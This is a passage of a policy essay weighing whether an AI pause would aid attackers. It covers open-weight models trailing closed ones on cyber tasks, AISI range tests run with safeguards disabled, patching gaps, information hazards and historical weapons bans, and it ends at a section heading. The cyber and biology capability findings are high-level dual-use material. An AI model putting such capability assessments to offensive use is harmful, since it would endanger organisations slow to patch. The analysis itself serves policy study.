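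A pause stops leading developers from reaching new capabilities, but it doesn't stop existing capabilities from getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect a joint pause to work only while few actors have the dangerous capability. They think a long pause would need worldwide coordination and strict oversight of computing power, and might fail even then.

How long a pause could last before criminals could afford to train an equivalent model depends on how fast training costs fall. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. If its price fell at the same rate, an equivalent model would cost about $56 million after six months, which hardly any criminal could pay, but only $100,000 after six years. Costs might fall more slowly during a pause,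 since the leading developers make many of the discoveries that cut costs and would have less reason to look for them.

### The gap in cybersecurity

For most criminals, the important date is the release of a good open-weight model, which comes long before they could train one themselves. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI on 16 October 2026, Barry estimated that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, matched the cybersecurity scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated that the gap in general ability was 93 days in early December.

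Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had reached a similar figure in July. It tested models on 70 short security tasks and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks and one released almost seven months before it on the ranges. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of a closed model from February 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as "preparation time" for defenders.

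The table shows how a pause would affect a six-month gap. It lists the best AI available to each side, measured in months of normal progress from the frontier on the day the pause begins. Open developers are assumed to continue at their normal speed until they reach the limit, if there is one.

| Months since the start | No pause | Pause at today's frontier, binding everyone | Pause that open developers ignore |
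|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defenders 0, attackers −6 | Defenders 0, attackers −6 | Defenders 0, attackers −6 |
| 6 | Defenders 6, attackers 0 | Both 0 | Both 0 |
| 12 | Defenders 12, attackers 6 | Both 0 | Both 6 |

For the first six months, attackers get the same tools in every scenario, so a pause only takes away defenders' advantage. It helps later only if it also binds open developers. In that case, attackers at month 12 are six months of progress behind where they would have been. If open developers ignore the pause, attackers have the same tools they would have had without it. Defenders lose their head start but don't fall behind, because they can download the same open models.

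A pause no longer than the gap therefore looks like a bad choice in this example. Open developers would catch up just as it ended and, if they kept up their speed, the pause would not delay attackers at all. This counts against a six-month pause like the one proposed in March 2023, at least if today's gap is a fair guide.

The case for a pause is stronger if two assumptions in the example change. First, open developers may make progress partly by copying the leaders, in which case they would slow down when the leaders stop. Second, governments could set the limit at the level of the best open models instead of the best closed ones. Nobody could then train a new model to close the gap, so attackers would stay six months behind unless they stole a stronger model or bought access to one. Criminals who already use the newest closed models through illegal resellers have almost no gap to close,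 so a pause would limit the threat they pose from the first day.

A pause would also give defenders more time to use the tools they have. Without a pause, the attackers' best tool is always one that defenders have had for six months. Under a pause that binds everyone, defenders would have had it for 12 months by month 12 and for 18 months by month 18. The value of this extra time depends on whether defenders need more time or better models.

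### Whether defenders need ever stronger models

Gates's argument requires the defenders' AI to be at least as good as the attackers'. The case for this has grown stronger as models have improved at breaking into networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a small and weakly defended company network. AISI reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

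AISI then built harder ranges with the NCSC's advice. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The range had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

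AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect what the models do in public use. The results are a better guide to what people could do with an equally capable open model, because users can remove its safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by September 2026, so such a model could appear in the spring of 2027 if open models keep trailing closed ones by the gap AISI measured. AISI cautions that this gap does not predict whether open developers will match the latest jumps in ability.

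The strongest models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the security company's tests of the model on real software and hardware. Astra had a 39 per cent success rate on hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top class. Even so, OpenAI said before releasing Astra that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of danger, which includes models that can carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets without human help.

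These tests show that attackers with such a model would be formidable and that a defender with the same model could find many of its own weaknesses first, but not that most victims need the model to defend themselves. Martin reports that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting in November were new, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might change. Organisations that had neglected basic security were losing to attackers with tools far weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, and giving defenders a stronger model would not by itself have led those organisations to install updates.

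### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Defenders are certainly finding more software vulnerabilities. The number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Most of these flaws were probably there all along, so a higher count can be good news if someone repairs them.

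Repairs have increased too. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand in a month. He said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. However, VulnCheck found that attackers still exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws. Because the number of recorded flaws has doubled while that share has held steady, about twice as many flaws are being exploited.

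Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in other people's software. VulnCheck's critical review of the ledger counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), so about 4 per cent had a recorded fix. AI was clearly finding flaws faster than maintainers were fixing them, though some of the reports were presumably recent and maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger doesn't show.

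Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained in September why defenders struggle to keep up. An attacker's program can detect whether an attack worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders often have no clear sign of success, and they work on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the breakdown they were trying to prevent. Someone therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can" (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

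A fix also has to reach the people who use the software. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that AI can turn a published security fix into a working attack before users receive the update. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, and lists the work in its *Open-weight models*. A stronger model might help a company write the fix sooner, but the company would still have to test it and get it to every user.

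Defenders in 2026 seem to lack time and people more than capability. A pause would let them use existing models to work through the flaws they already know about. They might miss flaws that only a stronger model could find, but criminals without such a model would probably miss them too. A hostile state that had secretly trained a stronger model could still find them.

Better models could eventually do more of the repair work. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon says making such agents safe enough to act alone is an unsolved problem. Researchers could do much of that safety work during a pause, since it depends partly on learning how far to trust existing models.

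### When a new model protects people and when it arms attackers

On one view, stronger models in responsible hands protect everyone. Leading developers find dangerous capabilities first and can use them for defence while criminals have only weaker models. Pilz and colleagues add that even if capabilities levelled off, leading developers could run many more copies than criminals could afford. In a pause, these developers would lose their advantage, and the table shows how quickly that could happen.

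The opposite view is that attackers also soon gain the capabilities of each new model. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for AI-driven threats. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* took this to mean that governments no longer believed they could keep powerful cyber AI out of the wrong hands, and agreed with them. If so, defenders have a few months after each frontier advance to prepare before criminals have the same capabilities.

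Which view is right depends mostly on whether flaws found by a new model are fixed before criminals get an equally good open model. Suppose criminals get one six months later. If everyone has installed the fix by then, they can't use the flaw. If the repair takes a year, they have six months to find the flaw while it is still open. Large software companies that update their products automatically can often finish within six months. Volunteers who maintain free software, and hospitals or factories that can't easily shut down their systems, may not. The same model can therefore make the large companies safer and the others less safe.

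Events in 2026 offer a partial test. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, later reached the same level. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert saw little public evidence of change and argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from the start.

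A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". At the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expected a costly period in which the industry would have to change how it works with software. Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, so harm need not rise in proportion to the number of flaws found.

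The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that began at roughly the time GLM-5.3 came out, which fits the view that new models help attackers. But the agency said the tools gave typical attackers no new capability, only more speed and scale at lower cost. Overall, the evidence contradicts the prediction of immediate disaster but supports a milder version of it. Open models do reach criminals within months, and criminals use them mostly against organisations that are slow to fix security flaws.

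### If existing models are already dangerous enough

A limit on future training protects people only from capabilities that models don't have yet. If criminals can already do serious harm with an open model such as GLM-5.3, a pause cannot take that model away from them. People would then depend on repairs, better basic security and the police. A pause could make matters worse if defenders needed a stronger model to keep up, though so far they seem to need more time rather than a stronger model.

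The outlook is different if the danger lies in closed models that have no open equivalent, which may include GPT-6.2 Astra. A pause on training anything stronger than Astra would still let its developer sell it, with safeguards, and let open developers catch up. Governments that wanted to keep such abilities from criminals would have to restrict the release of weights, protect closed models from theft, or set the pause's limit low enough to stop open developers as well.

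A pause protects best against capabilities that no model has yet. If everyone observes it, criminals can't get those capabilities, and the defenders' lost head start matters less because there is nothing new to defend against. People therefore have good reason to favour a pause if they expect the worst dangers to come from future models, and to see it as a distraction from fixing existing weaknesses if they think the most dangerous capabilities can already be downloaded.

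### Why biology may be different

In biology, the defenders' head start may be worth much less. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, but vaccines and treatments take time to develop, test, manufacture and distribute. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model that predicts protein behaviour might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. If attackers have that much of an advantage, Gates's condition fails, because having the better AI would not be enough to hold them off.

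In that case, a pause would give up little protection, while limiting the tools available to attackers would be worth more. This holds only for abilities that open models lack, and open models are not far behind. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks. The model refused none of the tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. These findings don't show that a criminal could carry out an attack with the model's help, since that also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

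A pause defined by training compute could also miss the most relevant systems. Pilz and colleagues warn that specialised biological tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could help in making weapons. AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3 to train, so a limit aimed at frontier models would not cover such tools. Pilz and colleagues recommend defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as controls on laboratory equipment and checks by companies that make DNA to order.

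## How a warning can help bad actors even if nobody pauses

Even if every developer ignores a call to pause AI, the warning might still help bad actors. Terrorists could learn from it about a danger they had overlooked. Investors could take the alarm as a sign that AI is worth owning. A company could repeat the warning to hold back its competitors.

### Drawing attention to a danger

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that merely drawing attention to a potent idea can increase risk, even when the idea is already public. He calls this an attention hazard. An attacker has many ways to do harm and must work out which are most likely to succeed. When defenders debate their worst weaknesses in public, they help the attacker choose, and the better their analysis is, the more it helps.

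Al-Qaeda is the clearest example. After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan, a journalist in Kabul bought two computers that the seller said had come from the office of the group's military chief. They held a message of 15 April 1999 in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easily people could make them. The group started a programme the next month. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna suggest in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* that "the enemy" may have been the US defence secretary, William Cohen, who in November 1997 had held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax an attacker would need to devastate Washington.

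A decision-maker's own account of what gave him an idea is unusually good evidence, but not conclusive. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Al-Qaeda also had a committee for weapons of mass destruction from the early 1990s. Western warnings therefore probably steered an existing ambition towards one kind of weapon, which is enough to count as an attention hazard.

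The programme went badly. It began with a budget of a few thousand dollars. Its first scientist never obtained the pathogen, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The invasion forced his successor to abandon the laboratory. Al-Qaeda had learned from the warnings what to look for, but it still lacked the specialists and materials it needed.

A state can do more with the same kind of hint. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how Western governments publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 international agreement, and how Japan took this as a sign that those governments thought the weapons useful. Japan went on to develop its own and use them in the Second World War. This case is closer to a call for a pause, because the hint came from an attempt at prohibition.

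### What Georgy Flyorov inferred from silence

Withholding information can also reveal a secret. During the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union start its own.

Historians doubt that his letter was decisive. In a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books, the physicist Rudolf Peierls notes that Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained a British report saying a bomb was feasible. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says the report reached Moscow in October 1941, but officials did nothing with it at first. The German army was advancing on the city, and the head of the secret police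 suspected the report was a trap. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. The project stayed small until August 1945, when Stalin turned it into a crash programme after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima.

Flyorov's inference shows that experts can learn from what others stop publishing. It probably changed little, though, because physicists in several countries were already pursuing the same idea, and seeing the bomb work affected Stalin's priorities far more than reading that it was possible.

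Late attempts at secrecy can also draw attention to the idea being hidden. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices such an attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues add that a public row over whether scientists should have released something publicises it. If campaigners stopped warning about AI now, people would still remember the earlier warnings.

### How much a general warning about AI adds

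Lewis and colleagues suggest judging information by how much capacity for harm it adds to what is already widely available. By that standard, al-Zawahiri learned something from Western officials in 1999, if his own account is right. A criminal in 2026 learns almost nothing from an open letter about AI, because attackers are already using AI and anyone can read how well new models break into computer networks. A warning that future systems might escape human control is even less useful to a criminal, who would want a system that obeys.

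Bostrom would object that further discussion can still make a known idea more prominent. But how much this matters depends on the audience. According to Lewis and colleagues, a few sophisticated adversaries will probably find an easy idea on their own, so publishing it does little extra harm. Publicity is riskier when there are many unsophisticated adversaries, because some of them would never have thought of the idea, and AI makes this group more dangerous.

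A warning could help bad actors if it points to something specific, such as which biological tool is most open to misuse or which widely used program has an unrepaired flaw. Someone can argue for a pause without giving such details. Security researchers and people who test models for dangerous abilities risk revealing them much more often than people who sign an open letter.

To show that pause campaigns have caused this kind of harm, critics would need something like al-Zawahiri's message: an offender's statement that a warning about AI gave him the idea, and some reason to think he would not have had it otherwise. The critics discussed here haven't produced one. That is only weak evidence that none exists, since al-Zawahiri's message came to light because a journalist happened to buy the computer that held it.

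Careful wording would remove most of the remaining risk. The 2018 paper *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* omits the citations from one paragraph on the grounds that each repetition makes dangerous details easier for everyone to find. Campaigners can likewise warn publicly of a broad danger and share the details privately with people who can act on them.

But withholding details also has a drawback. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because no known treatment seemed to work against it. As a result, fewer laboratories could look for a treatment or discover that the alarm was false. Lewis and colleagues recount that when others received samples, their tests contradicted the original finding about treatments.

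### Warnings as advertising

A warning that AI could kill everybody also implies that AI could be extraordinarily powerful, and some listeners may respond by wanting to build it first or to invest in whoever does. The best-known evidence is Sam Altman's statement on 3 February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what a human mind can do. TIME (2023) describes Yudkowsky as a founder of the field of AI alignment who has warned for more than two decades that powerful AI could kill all of humanity.

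In a post that the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, Altman claimed that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". The last claim is first-hand testimony from OpenAI's chief executive, but it is also a jab at a critic. Smoking Robot presents the post as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had more or less blamed Altman and his peers for humanity's coming end.

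Other accounts support the claim about DeepMind but suggest that the warning itself mattered less. *Book Review*, an online review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes how DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg went to America to find investors. At the Singularity Summit, a convention for people who believed superhuman AI was coming, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to Peter Thiel, who invested. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, dates this to 2010. The founders had already decided to build AI, and Yudkowsky gave them a contact. His writings may have helped bring together the people who met at the summit, but that is a weaker claim than that fear of AI persuaded Thiel to invest.

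Altman was also not describing a call for a pause. Yudkowsky's early work was about making powerful AI safe, which assumes that somebody will build it. According to TIME, he began telling people not to build it at all only after he had lost hope of making it safe, starting with a podcast in February 2023. OpenAI and DeepMind were long established by then.

Early warnings about AI probably had more potential to draw people into the field than recent ones. According to *Sam Altman says he ‘stalked’ his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025), many researchers were hesitant to work on AGI in 2014, when Altman was trying to recruit Ilya Sutskever as a co-founder. Someone who treated the subject as urgent could change another person's career. By March 2023, OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4, and investors didn't need an open letter to know that AI was powerful.

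Even if the early warnings helped create OpenAI and DeepMind, whether they did harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a company with no interest in safety would have led the field, the warnings may have drawn more careful people into a race that would have happened anyway. If progress would have come several years later, the warnings may have taken away time that safety researchers needed. Altman's remark doesn't show which is more likely.

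### Where the money came from

ChatGPT's launch better explains the recent rush of investment. Hetzner (2025), drawing on excerpts from Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, reports that the launch set off "a funding gold rush" that Sutskever, who worried about safety, could no longer control. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost four months before the pause letter, so the letter can't have started the rush, though it might have added to it.

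Companies also advertise their abilities directly. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, a forum post from the period after GPT-4's release, argues that DeepMind led the publicity around AGI from about 2013 to 2016 and then became quieter. Its author suspects that DeepMind did this on purpose, to avoid making AGI research look glamorous, and praises the choice. The post offers no direct evidence of DeepMind's motives, but it points to impressive demonstrations as a plainer form of advertising than warnings.

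Anthropic's revenue growth doesn't clearly support the advertising theory, even though its leaders warn about AI more than most. The company's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion by August. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, attributes the growth partly to demand for its coding tools, which customers have reason to buy regardless of any warnings about extinction.

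Some people in the industry think that warnings are bad for business. In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei was adding to the public dislike of AI that had contributed to opposition to data centres, and asked him to present a more positive picture. Amodei replied that the dislike was mainly "a crisis of trust" and that companies had yet to deliver the benefits they had promised. The same warning could attract investors and repel the public, so Baker's complaint doesn't refute the theory that warnings serve as advertising. Critics who claim both that warnings sell AI and that they ruin its reputation need to say which audience each claim is about.

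Better evidence would come from investors or founders who said that a warning had drawn them into AI, especially in private documents written at the time. Researchers could also compare investment after prominent warnings with investment after major product launches. Altman's testimony makes it plausible that warnings had some effect in the years before OpenAI was founded, but no comparable evidence shows that the pause letters drew in money or new competitors.

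### What careful wording can and cannot do

Campaigners can't entirely avoid advertising AI's power, because a weak technology would not need a pause. But a warning makes two claims about that power. One is that AI would give the winner a large advantage, which encourages racing, and the other is that losing control of it would do great harm, which discourages racing. In Roussel and colleagues' model of an AI race, W is the winner's advantage and C is the cost to both sides if the winner loses control. Two equally capable states that estimate W at 0.7 and C at 1 would each match a pause by the other. If a warning persuades them only that AI will be more decisive than they had thought, raising W to 1, each would rather race. If it also persuades them that losing control would be twice as bad, raising C to 2, they would match a pause again.

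So a warning is less likely to start a race if it stresses that the most powerful systems may be beyond anyone's control and says little about how much the winner would gain. Politicians often do the opposite. When President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier*, which shares its name with the employees' letter. Amodei's essay that month warned of both loss of control and Chinese dominance. Readers who accepted only the second warning would have had a reason to speed up.

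### Musk's signature and xAI

A warning can be sincere and still benefit the person who gives it. It can also be a tactic, and Elon Musk is the person most often suspected of using it as one. Musk already had an AI company when he signed the pause letter. He incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the letter and four months before the company's public launch.

The proposed six-month pause would have favored new companies. OpenAI would have had to stop at GPT-4, while a newcomer with no comparable model could have kept working until it reached that level. At the leaders' normal pace, it could have closed six months of the gap. O'Reilly's *Pause AI?*, a commentary on the letter, asked whether the letter's purpose was to give "certain bad actors" time to build an AI that suited their politics. The writer named nobody, offered no evidence and admitted to having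 no answer.

The dates don't show why Musk signed. He has cited Yudkowsky's ideas about the dangers of AI, so he may have both believed the warning and wanted his own AI company. In September 2026 he called Amodei "right" about slowing down, although a joint slowdown would also have held back the leading AI company he ran by then. In any case, most of the 2023 letter's thousands of other signatories had no AI company to promote.

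Private messages would be better evidence of motive, and Musk's lawsuit against Altman has made one public. In an October 2022 email, which Willison reproduces, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board in favour of releasing a small open model. He thought one advantage was that this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email is about an open release, not a safety warning, but it shows that an AI company's leader could treat an apparently generous act as a way to hinder competitors. Critics would need a similar document to prove the same about a warning.

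### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that it can easily follow but its competitors can't, especially startups and developers of open-weight models. In August 2026 he mocked a proposed regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China carried on without such delays.

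The argument began when Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic's spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed it himself. The remark is poor evidence of a strategy because it is second-hand and disputed.

Amodei's reply, which is easier to check, was that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had favoured exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level, or cover only the most advanced models. He also wanted rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks.

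With such exemptions, much of the charge no longer applies to small startups. The exemptions do less for a startup growing into a serious rival, which would cross the threshold just as it began to threaten the leaders. Kahn concedes that large companies usually find it easier to comply with regulation, but points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, though opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

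A company's willingness to accept disadvantages that its rivals avoid is also some evidence of its sincerity. OpenAI's partial pause after the Hugging Face break-in lasted two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. Those delays gave its competitors a chance to gain ground, which is more consistent with real worry than with a plan to weaken rivals. However, a company that has just caused a break-in also has legal and commercial reasons to be careful.

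Careful wording can do little to dispel this suspicion, because a sincere company and a cynical one could publish the same sentence. The details of the proposed rules are more informative, especially whom they bind and whether they would burden the company asking for them the most.

### The antitrust suit

Paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in California on 18 September 2026, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. They say most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September. Amodei published his essay that day, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each responded in agreement. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the four named plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their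 subscriptions worth less.

Sacks accuses one company of using the government against its rivals, whereas the plaintiffs accuse the rivals of acting together against their customers. A joint slowdown could save all four companies money and spare them the risk of falling behind, whether or not it improved safety.

So far these are allegations. The executives have publicly supported slowing down, but that doesn't show they agreed to limit what they sell. Private commitments would strengthen the case, as would coordinated cuts in training or delayed releases that the companies' separate reasons could not explain. The one firm promise that followed Amodei's essay was to let outside evaluators in, which does not slow anyone's training. Amodei had also acknowledged the legal problem in advance and asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies or "at least enable" them.

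The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself for safety, and according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't oppose companies asking the government for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies governed its safety. On this view, the danger Amodei describes is a reason not to leave the decision to him.

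Companies can still give a warning in a legally safer way by addressing the government and promising nothing to one another, but they may be sued anyway. The employees' July letter appealed to the government, yet the plaintiffs cite it as an early sign of the alleged conspiracy, pointing to its remark about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

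## Past bans and pauses, and whether an AI pause could be enforced

In the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, published a week after the March 2023 letter, policy researchers Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole recall that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons during the Cold War and "raced ahead with their development". They conclude that good actors will need AI to block bad ones. In three other cases from biology, some people stopped work that others could have continued. Together, the four cases give a better idea of when restraint holds and whether cheats benefit from it.

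### The secret Soviet weapons programme

President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States finished destroying its stocks in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect three years later. Britain had proposed a treaty with verification provisions, but American and Soviet negotiators removed them. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built what *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) calls by far the largest and most sophisticated programme in the world.

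This programme dated from 1928, so American restraint did not start it. Zilinskas traces its expansion partly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership. Political interference had crippled Soviet genetics for decades, and Ovchinnikov seems to have decided that the quickest way to get money for modern biology was to promise weapons. He probably also argued that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new germs. Smithson (2025) writes in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that officials told many of the programme's scientists they were defending their country against an aggressive American effort.

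The Americans had invited Soviet ministers to see their converted weapons laboratories, but the ministers were dismissive. Until mid-1971, American agents also fed Moscow false reports that the United States had kept a secret programme. These reports gave Moscow a reason to doubt that the Americans had stopped, but they may have had no effect, since no available record of the Soviet leadership mentions them.

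The first public clue came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The outbreak killed 68 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth within a year but badly underestimated the programme. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected and described a programme ten times as large as the West had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Biohazard*, by the programme's former deputy director Ken Alibek, describes more than forty sites. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, two decades after the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

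The Soviet Union certainly cheated on the ban, but what it gained is unclear. Its scientists made germs that resisted antibiotics, though accounts differ on whether the military ever stockpiled them. Historians still don't know whom the weapons were meant for or how the generals planned to use them. The United States lost little by stopping, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Keeping its own biological weapons would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme, since the two programmes had existed side by side since the 1940s.

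The United States lost little defensive ability by giving up its anthrax weapons, because they could not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax. A country that stopped developing AI might lose more, because defenders can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do.

The convention has 189 parties but still has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The United States rejected a draft verification system in 2001. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the US government believes Russia still has an offensive programme. Many governments think inspections could not work, because a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. Smithson disagrees and cites Iraq, where United Nations inspectors exposed a hidden programme after the 1991 Gulf War. However, those inspectors had unusually strong powers because Iraq had just lost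 the war.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that the experiments might accidentally create new diseases. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Both it and Berg's *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) say that everyone observed the moratorium.

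About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume the work under strict safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then made the rules a condition of its funding (South Seattle Emerald, *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar*, 2025). The rules are still in force in the United States, according to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025).

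Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium, so the claim that everyone observed it covers only work that other scientists could see. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the secret weapons programme. The National Library of Medicine identifies the delegation's leader as A. A. Bayov, also spelled Baev. In 1971, he and other scientists had urged the Soviet leadership to apply the new genetics to weapons. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda because they thought the Biological Weapons Convention already dealt with them. Later in 1975, Smithson writes, the Soviet programme approved a plan to engineer germs in five ways.

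There is no evidence that Soviet scientists broke the moratorium during the months it lasted, and they may have been too far behind to try. If they had, Western scientists would probably not have found out until the defections more than a decade later.

The moratorium allowed time to write safety rules, and Berg believes it also won the public's trust and helped avert restrictive laws. Researchers went on to do hundreds of millions of experiments, and the feared diseases never appeared. The danger turned out to be small, but the precaution did little harm, partly because the pause was short and the people who stopped had a clear way to start again.

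They also had less money at stake than AI companies do, though more than most of them knew. A few weeks before the conference, Berg learned that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had applied to patent a key technique. He told no one, fearing that the meeting would look like a way to get rich. The patent eventually earned about $255 million. In 2004 Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for newer disputes, which he saw as full of economic self-interest and moral conflict.

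### The pause in funding for riskier virus research

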